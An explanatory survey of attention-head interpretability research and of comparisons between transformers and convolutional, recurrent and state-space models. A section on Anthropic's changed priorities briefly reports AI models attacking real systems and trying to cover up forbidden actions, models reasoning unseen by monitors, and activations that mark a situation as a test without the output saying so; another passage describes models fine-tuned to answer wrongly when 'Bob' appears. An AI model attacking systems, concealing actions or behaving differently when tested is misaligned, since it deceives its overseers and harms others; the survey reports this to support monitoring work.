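QK attribution explains why a head attended to one token in one prompt. But a label such as "direct-object head" or "answer-selection head" implies that the head does the same job in every text and that the model depends on it. Researchers first removed particular heads to test whether models depend on them. More recently, they have examined what a single head does across many texts.

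### Removing heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 encoder heads of translation transformers and defined three functions. A positional head puts its largest weight on the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head links words in a certain grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation. The third function, attending to rare words, belongs to a single head in the first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head put its largest weight on the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding sentences made up only of very common words.

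They used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each head contributed to the model's top-scoring word. In every layer, a few heads contributed far more than the others. They also calculated the average of each head's largest attention weight, which they call its confidence. The confident heads were mostly the important ones, but the rare-word head was an exception. It was the most important head in the first layer, but its confidence was low, so anyone looking only for sharp attention maps would have missed it.

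To find out how many heads the encoder needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned number and continued training with a penalty for every number above zero. On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, this switched off all but 10 of the encoder's 48 heads and lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On subtitles, it switched off all but 4 and lowered BLEU by 0.25. The positional and syntactic heads were switched off last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had all the functions the researchers had identified.

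So in these models, the heads with recognisable functions are also the ones that matter most. But training continued while heads were being removed, so the remaining heads could adapt. The small losses show that ten heads are enough for a good encoder, though the other 38 may still have contributed to the original model. Some of the remaining heads also had more than one function, such as linking subjects to verbs and verbs to objects.

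Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads without this extra training in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed very little to its performance. Some heads with strong attention were dispensable, while some inconspicuous ones proved critical. (The same review states that Voita and colleagues' positional heads were among the least important, but Voita and colleagues found the opposite.)

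A small loss in performance after removing one head is hard to interpret because other heads may compensate, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. Voita and colleagues often found several heads for the same grammatical relation, which makes such compensation more likely. Setting a head's output to zero can also give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, so some researchers use the head's average output instead.

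A large loss shows that the model depends on the head for the tested task, but not what the head contributes to that task or what it does in other texts.

### One head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study heads across a broad sample of text. For each head, the tool shows the texts in which the head attends most strongly and plots its queries, keys and outputs. It also runs QK attribution, and a similar analysis of the OV circuit lists the features the head reads at one token and writes at another. Luger and colleagues applied HeadVis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two heads that earlier studies had already explained on a particular task.

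Earlier researchers had called one attention head in an early layer a line width head. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model work out how long the current line is. HeadVis showed that the head also does two unrelated things. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

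These three behaviours might still be one behaviour if tokens that look different to us produce similar queries and keys in the head. To check this, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated functions. They treat the clusters as a starting point rather than proof, because a direction in which vectors vary a lot may have no effect on the attention scores.

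Even among years, the head's behaviour is not uniform. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, but the head attends strongly only for those up to 1986. The remaining 13 years are a small share of the 1,000, but they are probably among the years the model reads about most often. Neither the attention maps nor the QK attributions showed any sign of this exception.

### One general behaviour or many similar ones

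The head that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions was most active in texts that contained no such questions. Luger and colleagues found that these texts included a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In each text, the head attended to content that the model had already marked as relevant, and copied that content when the model was about to produce something that matched it.

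One could describe the head's behavior as a single function or as many functions with a common template. A single function would fit the finding that the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, but the features involved were completely different from one kind of text to another, which suggests many functions. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

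The head's weights provide some evidence that it has a single function. The "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix turns them into similar keys, so the head responds to them in much the same way. In the line width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature are all about years.

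Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has a single function, but they have examined only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test on the rest. "Copies relevant content" is so broad that almost any example of copying would fit it. A narrower description, such as "selects the answer to a multiple-choice question", is easy to test but wrong for most of the texts in which the head is active.

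### Attending to the odd one out

A third head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one sentence it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. This counts against the initial impression that the head links things that belong together.

Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and place them all in one country, although one city is elsewhere. At the country's name, the head put more weight on the foreign city than on any of the others in 98% of sentences. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

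The head's weights show that it gives the foreign city most of its attention by suppressing the country's own cities, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. The attention map alone suggests that the head searches for the foreign city. The researchers measured the similarity between country and city vectors on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, at 0.17 on average. After the head turns them into queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. The country's own cities therefore get low attention scores, which leaves most of the weight on the foreign city.

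This pattern is much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the texts that activate the head have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region. The researchers conclude that same-set suppression is real but only part of what the head does.

The text about a trip to Zambia in the previous section shows one reason why the head's maps are hard to read. The head put a weight of 0.87 on an unrelated "a" when the text named Ivory Coast, but only 0.10 when Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, replaced it. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the head usually attends to the "a" more from a foreign country than from Zambia, though Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case.

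To find out how information about Zambia had reached "a", Luger and colleagues looked for earlier heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. They found one, and it writes exactly the features that the later head's keys pick up. A list of the words the later head attends to could not have revealed this, because the relevant information was in the vector at "a" and had nothing to do with the word itself.

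### Four obstacles to a full account

For feed-forward blocks, researchers can study the learned features of a transcoder instead of the neurons. Luger and colleagues want to split attention layers into similar units, but they describe four obstacles.

One is a shortage of worked examples. Nobody knows yet what these units would look like, so researchers study heads as a substitute, and they have explained very few in detail. They know especially little about heads that attend over long distances. Access to heads is no longer the problem. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version of HeadVis with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. But seeing attention patterns only helps people form hypotheses, and each of the heads above required its own experiments.

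Polysemantic heads are another obstacle, although Luger and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this one. A neuron in a feed-forward block always writes in the same direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, so it could write about years in one and line width in another, and later layers could distinguish the two from its output alone. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this by splitting the line width head into three heads with one behaviour each and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

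A function could also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If it is common, studying or removing heads one at a time will miss such functions.

The last obstacle is that even the right units, once found, might be hard to describe. A learned feature in a transcoder reads one direction and writes one direction, which makes it fairly easy to describe. Attention may need units with many more dimensions. If a head's queries and keys were single numbers, the attention score would be their product, so every positive query would rank the tokens in the same order, and every negative query in the reverse order. Within a given set of tokens, only those with the highest and lowest keys could ever receive the largest weight. An induction head has to match each word with its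 own earlier occurrence, which takes more than one dimension. Luger and colleagues think most units might need between two and six dimensions, a number researchers have managed to interpret before, but some might need nearly as many as a whole head.

Several methods split the output of an attention layer into single directions. In principle, this can separate the functions of a polysemantic head and reassemble a function that several heads share. But if a head can copy any word, these methods also split it into many pieces, even though "copies the word" may be the better description.

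### Replacing heads with programs

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) provides the most optimistic evidence that many heads have a simple description. The researchers used a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, to write a short Python program for each of 1,664 heads from BERT (144), GPT-2 (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672). They gave the language model a summary of each head's largest attention weights on simple children's stories, and the program had to predict the attention map from the text alone. The language model could revise each program once after they gave it the program's errors. The whole set of programs cost about $150.

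A program is a stricter kind of explanation than a label, because anyone can run it on new text and compare the result with the real attention map. Hayes and colleagues compared the program's weight with the real one for every pair of tokens, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 100%. With the best program for each head, the averages were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives lower figures for the first two (61% and 67%). Most of BERT's heads fitted poorly, even though Clark and colleagues found heads for particular grammatical relations in that model.

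Attention sinks can inflate these scores. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and the program puts all its weight there, the match is 0.8/1.2 = 67%, about the average for GPT-2. Such a program doesn't describe the other 20%, which may be the part that matters. First-token programs are very common in GPT-2, especially in the early layers. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a rule that always picks the first token.

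The programs also don't describe individual heads very precisely. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own. In Llama-3B, a small number of programs fitted nearly all the heads moderately well. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs capture the right family of behaviour but not the differences within it.

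In the more important test, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention weights with the programs' output, starting with the best-fitting heads, and measured perplexity on the same kind of stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. With programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads were replaced. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads also did less harm than deleting the same heads at every level tested, so the programs must capture something these models use. In TinyLlama, replacing and deleting were equally harmful up to about a quarter of all heads, probably because the first heads chosen were mostly attention sinks.

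They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss with 30–40% of the heads replaced. They conclude that their method can almost completely capture the function of that share of heads, but the comparison with deletion doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model answers just as well without a head, these questions can't show whether a program has captured what the head does. Each score is also based on only 200 questions, so chance alone could move it by several percentage points.

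Finally, the programs replace only the attention weights, so even a perfect program explains where a head attends but not what it does with the information. The head still uses its learned value and output matrices, so it copies whatever it copied before. For example, a program for a head that attends to the previous token would describe that attention perfectly without revealing that the head supplies the information an induction head needs.

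### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On 3 December 2026, the Anthropic team behind HeadVis and QK attribution announced that it had moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the earlier goal as breaking a network into interpretable components and working out how they interact to produce behaviour. The team now prioritises research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models' internal processing at other levels of description.

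The change of priorities is only weak evidence that a full account of attention is impossible. Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but most of the reasons for the change concern urgency. Anthropic needs to detect unwanted behaviour during training and use, and to find its cause. Recent cases include cyberattacks by AI models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful for detecting such behaviour, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

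Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems.

One of Anthropic's newer methods doesn't analyze attention heads. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a vector from the residual stream in words, and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and other methods supported these findings. The descriptions cover what a vector contains, but don't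 identify the heads that put the information there. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so researchers still have to check the descriptions by other means. Lindsey considers tools of this kind promising, and Anthropic already bases monitors on them, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Cammarata is more hopeful about explaining a network's own parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be extensions of a single one. For instance, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one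 job, and the same problem arises with the answer-selection head. The estimate covers only neurons, which each write in a single direction, so it doesn't show that attention heads are equally easy to describe.

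## Transformers compared with convolutional, recurrent and state-space models

Showing that transformers are more interpretable than other networks requires explaining both kinds and comparing the results, which few researchers have done. Ding and colleagues trained three translation architectures on the same data, and the transformer's attention weights matched human word alignments worst. Most newer comparisons use image classifiers, or language models that replace attention with a running state.

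### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two networks may produce different heatmaps because of their architecture, but also because they differ in training data, size or accuracy. The researchers may also have used different explanation methods, or a test that suits one network better.

Pretraining alone can greatly change how well a transformer's attention maps locate the relevant part of an image. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained to detect polyps in images of the colon after different kinds of pretraining or none. It uses the pointing game, which tests whether the brightest point of the last layer's attention map falls inside a box that medical experts drew around the polyp. The point fell inside the box in 36% of images after ordinary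 supervised pretraining and in 96% with no pretraining, although the model without pretraining was less accurate (96.0% against 99.7%). Someone comparing a pretrained transformer with a convolutional network trained from scratch could easily mistake an effect of pretraining for an effect of architecture.

The explanation method is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because a convolutional network has no attention map. Researchers can run one method, such as Grad-CAM, on both networks, but it may suit one of them better. If they instead give each network the method that suits it, they are comparing pairs of network and method. A black-box method, which measures only how the output changes with the input, treats all networks alike, but it ignores the attention weights that are supposed to make transformers easier to explain.

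A deletion test can also favour one network over another. If a network's confidence drops sharply as soon as a few patches turn black, even a random heatmap scores well.

### Thirteen methods on eight image models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs. The classifiers were ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, ViT-B/16, a transformer in which every patch can attend to every other, and six newer transformer variants. For example, Swin-B lets patches attend only within small windows, MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions, and EfficientViT (in two sizes) uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

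The pointing game measured how often the peak of each method's map landed in a box around the main object. Most of the objects are large and central, so a random point lands in the box 61% of the time. On ViT-B/16, the peak of attention rollout landed there 64% of the time, barely more often than chance. AttnLRP reached 83% and Grad-CAM 93%.

Rollout did produce the most stable maps. When the researchers altered the photographs slightly, its maps changed less than those of any other method on any of the models. But its maps were also nearly flat, so they had little detail that could change.

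Because the boxes are so easy to hit, Nishankar and colleagues also measured what share of a heatmap's total weight lies inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 18%. Here are some of the results for three models:

| Method | Peak in box: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Weight on object: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82% | 65% | 66% | 44% | 30% | 38% |
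| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 97% | 85% | 92% | 46% | 40% | 45% |
| Variance of gradient over noisy copies | 98% | 76% | 92% | 58% | 40% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% | 58% | 56% | 27% |
| AttnLRP | – | 83% | – | – | not measured | – |
| Attention rollout | – | 64% | – | – | not measured | – |

Results are much lower on the stricter score. With Grad-CAM on Swin-B, the peak was in the box in every photograph, but only 51% of the weight was on the object. No method put more than 60% of its weight on the object for any model. The rescoring covers only gradient methods and the two versions of Grad-CAM, so we don't know how rollout would have scored.

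All eleven methods that run on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 hit the box more often on ResNet-50, and all six methods in the rescoring also put more of their weight on the object with that model. These scores measure whether a heatmap highlights what a person would highlight, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so they don't show that ResNet-50 is more interpretable. The models also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and ViT-B/16 is over three times as large as ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about which methods fail where, not about how large the differences are. The hybrid MobileViT-v2 scored about as well as ResNet-50, which also makes it hard to attribute ViT-B/16's lower scores to attention itself.

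For each model, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the peak fell in the box. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, it was only 0.17. Grad-CAM is among the best methods on ResNet-50, but on that EfficientViT its peak fell in the box less often than a random point would. They attribute this to linear attention, which gives every position information from the whole image. Activity in the model's last layer is then spread more evenly than in Swin-B, and Grad-CAM's peak ends up in the wrong place.

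Rollout works on only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16, because the other six have no classification token that attends to every patch. AttnLRP is also limited to ViT-B/16 here, because its published software has no rules for the other models' kinds of attention. Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks, runs on all eight models. Anyone who claims that transformers come with attention maps that explain them should therefore specify which transformers they mean.

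The benchmark gives little evidence about faithfulness. One of its two faithfulness tests measures how well the heatmap's values correlate with the change in output when random sets of pixels are removed. The average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The other test separated the methods a little better, and rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, but those differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

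### Defects on silicon wafers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) got a much better result for attention. They trained four small networks from scratch to recognise defect patterns on wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 diagrams showing which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. They used attention rollout to explain ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer, and Grad-CAM to explain two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, which has no classification token.

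Their deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as they remove the highest-ranked pixels, so lower is better. They also tried RISE, a black-box method that covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the network's confidence each time. Each score in the first column below is an average over three training runs, while scores in the other columns come from one run each.

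| Network and its own method | Wafers, removed pixels set to zero | Wafers, RISE instead | Wafers, removed pixels blurred | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

The explanation method accounts for most of the transformers' advantage in the first column. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny, it scored 0.492, about the same as removing pixels at random (0.480). Grad-CAM was also no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks. So the experiment compares rollout, which works on these images, with Grad-CAM, which doesn't. Grad-CAM probably fails partly because the images are so small. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2 × 2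 cells, so Grad-CAM can do little more than pick a quarter of the wafer, while rollout scores 256 separate patches. The coarse map can't be the whole reason, because Grad-CAM also failed on ViT-Tiny, which has the same 256 patches.

The difference between the networks almost disappears with RISE, which scored about 0.1 on all four. This suggests that a suitable method can explain the convolutional networks about as well as the transformer. RISE also did better than rollout on ViT-Tiny, without using any attention weights. However, it is slow because it ran each network 4,000 times per image.

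The order also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as Picard and colleagues had found for other networks. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 came first and the two transformers came last. They argue that zero is the natural choice for wafers because it is the background value, while blurring a small cluster of faulty chips may leave part of the defect visible. This is a reasonable defence of the first column, but it doesn't apply to photographs, where no single pixel value represents the background.

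ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate network, with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over all classes) of 80%, compared with 90% for the convolutional networks. A weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain. Jia and colleagues checked this using only the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, and the networks' order stayed the same.

The order changes again in the last column. For this test, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of the networks to tell defective products from good ones in photographs. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the four, but its maps overlapped most with the actual defects (0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM). An engineer would probably have preferred the rollout maps, even though removing their highest-ranked pixels affected the network's answer least. RISE also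 did badly here, with scores from 0.656 to 0.938, so it doesn't work well in every case.

Jia and colleagues propose that an explanation method is more faithful the more closely it matches how the network itself moves information. The scores for ViT-Tiny on the wafers fit this idea, with Grad-CAM at 0.492, the last layer's attention map at 0.367 and full rollout at 0.211. They present the idea as a guide to which methods suit which networks, not as a ranking of architectures, because they think a faithfulness score describes a particular combination of network, method and way of removing pixels.

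### Attention maps and Grad-CAM on the same transformer

Several studies compare attention with Grad-CAM on vision transformers only. Chung and colleagues tested four versions of ViT-B/16 on each of four kinds of medical images: colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone X-rays. The last layer's attention map scored higher than Grad-CAM in the pointing game in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in 15 on overlap between the highlighted region and the experts' box.

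Attention had mixed results against the method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention with gradients and relevance scores. Attention scored higher in the pointing game in 10 cases, lower in 4 and the same in 2, but it had the smaller overlap in 13 of the 16. Chung and colleagues conclude that attention is useful for finding the single most important spot, and recommend Chefer's method for most purposes. They also warn that large boxes make every method look better than it is. On images of the oesophagus, one model's attention peak was in the box 98% of the time, although the model told healthy from inflamed tissue in only 69% of cases.

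Ayyar and colleagues also found that rollout did better than Grad-CAM on their photographs of Mexican buildings. Rollout had a better (lower) deletion score, 0.345 against 0.414, and its maps were slightly closer to where people had looked. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, however, Grad-CAM located the object far more often than rollout did, on the same ViT-B/16 architecture that Chung and colleagues used.

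Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to a transformer. In a convolutional network, they usually use the last feature map. In ViT-B/16, the final patch vectors receive no gradient because only the classification token determines the answer, so researchers have to choose an earlier point. Chung and colleagues chose the last self-attention layer, and Nishankar and colleagues chose the vectors that enter the last block. This choice can affect the results. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated their stability test with a different implementation of Grad-CAM, its average score on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 (lower is more stable).

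None of this shows that transformers are more interpretable than convolutional networks. If Grad-CAM works badly on a transformer, that may be a reason to use attention there, but it is not evidence of how well Grad-CAM explains the convolutional networks it was designed for.

### Attention-like maps from Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent network. Its state has a fixed size, so it needs much less computation than a transformer on long texts. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) showed that one can still calculate a table of token-to-token weights from Mamba.

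The derivation is short. For one channel (one entry of the token vectors), the state h and the output y at step t are

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input. Aₜ determines how much of the old state survives, Bₜ how much of the new token enters, and Cₜ what the model reads out. Mamba calculates all three from the tokens, so they differ from text to text. The state passes from one step to the next without any nonlinear function, so we can write out the third output as a sum:

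y₃ = C₃B₃x₃ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁

In a state-space layer, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the tokens, in which token j has the weight Cᵢ(Aᵢ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ. An LSTM's output doesn't split up this way, because its state goes through nonlinear functions at every step.

Suppose the state is a single number, with A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5 and C₃ = 1, and the three tokens have B values of 1, 0.2 and 1. The weights at position 3 are then 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 for the first token, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the second and 1 for the third. If the third token had set A₃ to 0.01 instead, the first two weights would be 0.009 and 0.002. So a token in Mamba loses weight because later tokens shrink its contribution to the state, not because another token gets a higher score.

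Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights can also be negative and don't have to add up to one. Mamba also produces far more tables of weights. A small vision model built on it has 384 channels per layer, each with its own table, while a transformer of similar size has 3 heads per layer. Ali and colleagues average the tables over the channels.

They then tested these maps on ImageNet photographs, comparing Vision Mamba with a vision transformer of the same size class. They blacked out pixels in order of relevance, as Chefer and colleagues had done, and averaged the accuracy. They also measured the share of pixels the heatmaps correctly marked as object or background. The "difference" column, calculated from their results, is the second score minus the first. All values are percentages.

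| Method | Model | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference | Pixels sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 67.6 |
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 59.7 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 | 71.0 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 66.8 |
| With gradients | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 | 74.7 |
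| With gradients | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 79.3 |

Mamba is usually less accurate than the transformer, whichever pixels are removed first. Ali and colleagues suggest that it may be more sensitive to black patches. Subtracting one score from the other partly corrects for this, because a network that loses accuracy after any damage scores low on both. By that measure, rollout works equally well on both models, and the other two methods work better on the transformer. The gradient-based method is modeled on one that Chefer and colleagues developed for transformers, and Ali and colleagues think the Mamba version needs further adjustment.

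They state that such scores can be used to compare methods on one model, but not to show that one model is more explainable than another. They aimed to show that maps from Mamba are about as useful as maps from a transformer. If so, a table of weights between tokens isn't a special advantage of transformers. The transformer's table is easier to get, since the model calculates it anyway.

The problems with attention maps also apply to Mamba. Each Mamba layer mixes neighbouring tokens with a short convolution before the step the table covers, and multiplies the result by a gate after it. The table leaves out both operations. *LaTIM* (2025) introduces another way to split Mamba's computation into contributions from individual tokens, with a small approximation error in one version and none in another. Its tests on copying, translation and retrieval suggest that Mamba has trouble recalling details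 from long texts because its focus on the relevant tokens is sparse and fades with distance.

### The same tools on recurrent language models

Much current interpretability work on transformers involves reading or changing the residual stream, without using attention maps. Mamba and RWKV (another modern recurrent design) also have a residual stream. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these methods on both architectures in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

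The first tool, steering, adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data, so this is one of the better-matched comparisons. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little effect on some behaviours, such as flattery, in either model. In a larger pair, RWKV and Llama 2, the effects were often smaller but more consistent in RWKV.

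They also tested the tuned lens, which trains a small linear translator for each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. For the third test, they fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When Mamba answered wrongly, simple classifiers trained only on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answer from its activity, much as they could with BTLM.

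Paulo and colleagues expected that the compressed state might make recurrent models easier to steer. Adding a vector to the state did change behaviour, but combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly. Their results suggest that these tools depend more on the residual stream than on attention. The researchers didn't test whether anyone can explain how a recurrent model moves information between tokens, which is what attention maps are supposed to show.

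Newer studies compare what the two kinds of model learn. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a small Mamba model and matched its learned features to those of Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They scored each pair of features by taking the tokens on which at least one was active and calculating the share on which both were. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a strongly aligned partner. But "strongly aligned" means a share above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores, and the best pair reached only 0.41. They picked each partner from 32,768 candidates and did not check how well random features would match. I don't think the study shows that the two models have nearly identical features, though it doesn't show that they differ either.

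Even if two models have similar features, their mechanisms may differ. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba and a transformer and reports a similarity of 0.78 for their activity but only 0.23 for their function.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examines how models recall which item followed another earlier in the text, as induction heads do. Transformers succeed by linking each pair of items as they process the text, the two-step mechanism Elhage and colleagues described. Mamba does almost as well and also uses induction, but through its short convolutions rather than its state-space part. A map of the kind Ali and colleagues derived covers only the state-space part, so it would leave out the component that makes the link. Several other state-space models seem to work out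 the association only at the last token, in a single layer. Researchers could not have told these mechanisms apart by comparing accuracy.

### Circuits in convolutional networks

Researchers traced circuits in convolutional networks before they traced them in transformers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, this work began in 2020 with InceptionV1, an image classifier with many neurons that respond to recognisable visual features.

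A convolutional network is easier to trace than a transformer in one respect. Its weights are the same for every image, so researchers can read from them what a neuron responds to. A transformer also gives researchers attention patterns to inspect, but explaining those patterns takes a separate method, such as QK attribution.

Transformers do have more interpretability tools today. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers developed many current techniques for transformers' residual streams, attention layers and feed-forward blocks, and that many don't apply directly to Mamba or RWKV. It lists open questions such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace effects from one state update to the next. This advantage may therefore reflect researchers' focus on transformers as much as how easy the architecture is to understand. The results of Paulo and colleagues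 suggest that researchers can close at least some of the gap by studying other architectures.

### What people can still inspect

Many recent models no longer produce a complete attention map. In linear attention without a softmax, the output for a query q is Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ. The model can keep a running sum of the products of keys and values in one matrix and multiply that matrix by each new query, without calculating the individual weights q·kⱼ. Someone who has the keys and queries can still work out those weights afterwards.

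Hybrid models combine recurrent layers like these with ordinary attention layers. Attention maps cover only the attention layers, so they miss any information that travels through the recurrent ones. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, developed a tool for the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid language models. In these layers, each token writes a small matrix, made from one key and one value, into the state. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same form, so a learned feature can replace a real write.

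In the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, Young replaced single writes with the learned feature most active at that point. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. Young also derived a formula for how much a write raises the score of a later word, which multiplies three numbers: how much of the write survives until then, how well the later query matches the write's key side, and how strongly the write's value side favours the word. This is close to an attention score times an OV circuit, with forgetting added. For eight features Young checked, the formula predicted the measured changes almost perfectly.

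So a recurrent state is not inherently opaque. But the replacement test did no better than chance in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared, which makes it hard to treat any one of them as a fixed part of the model.

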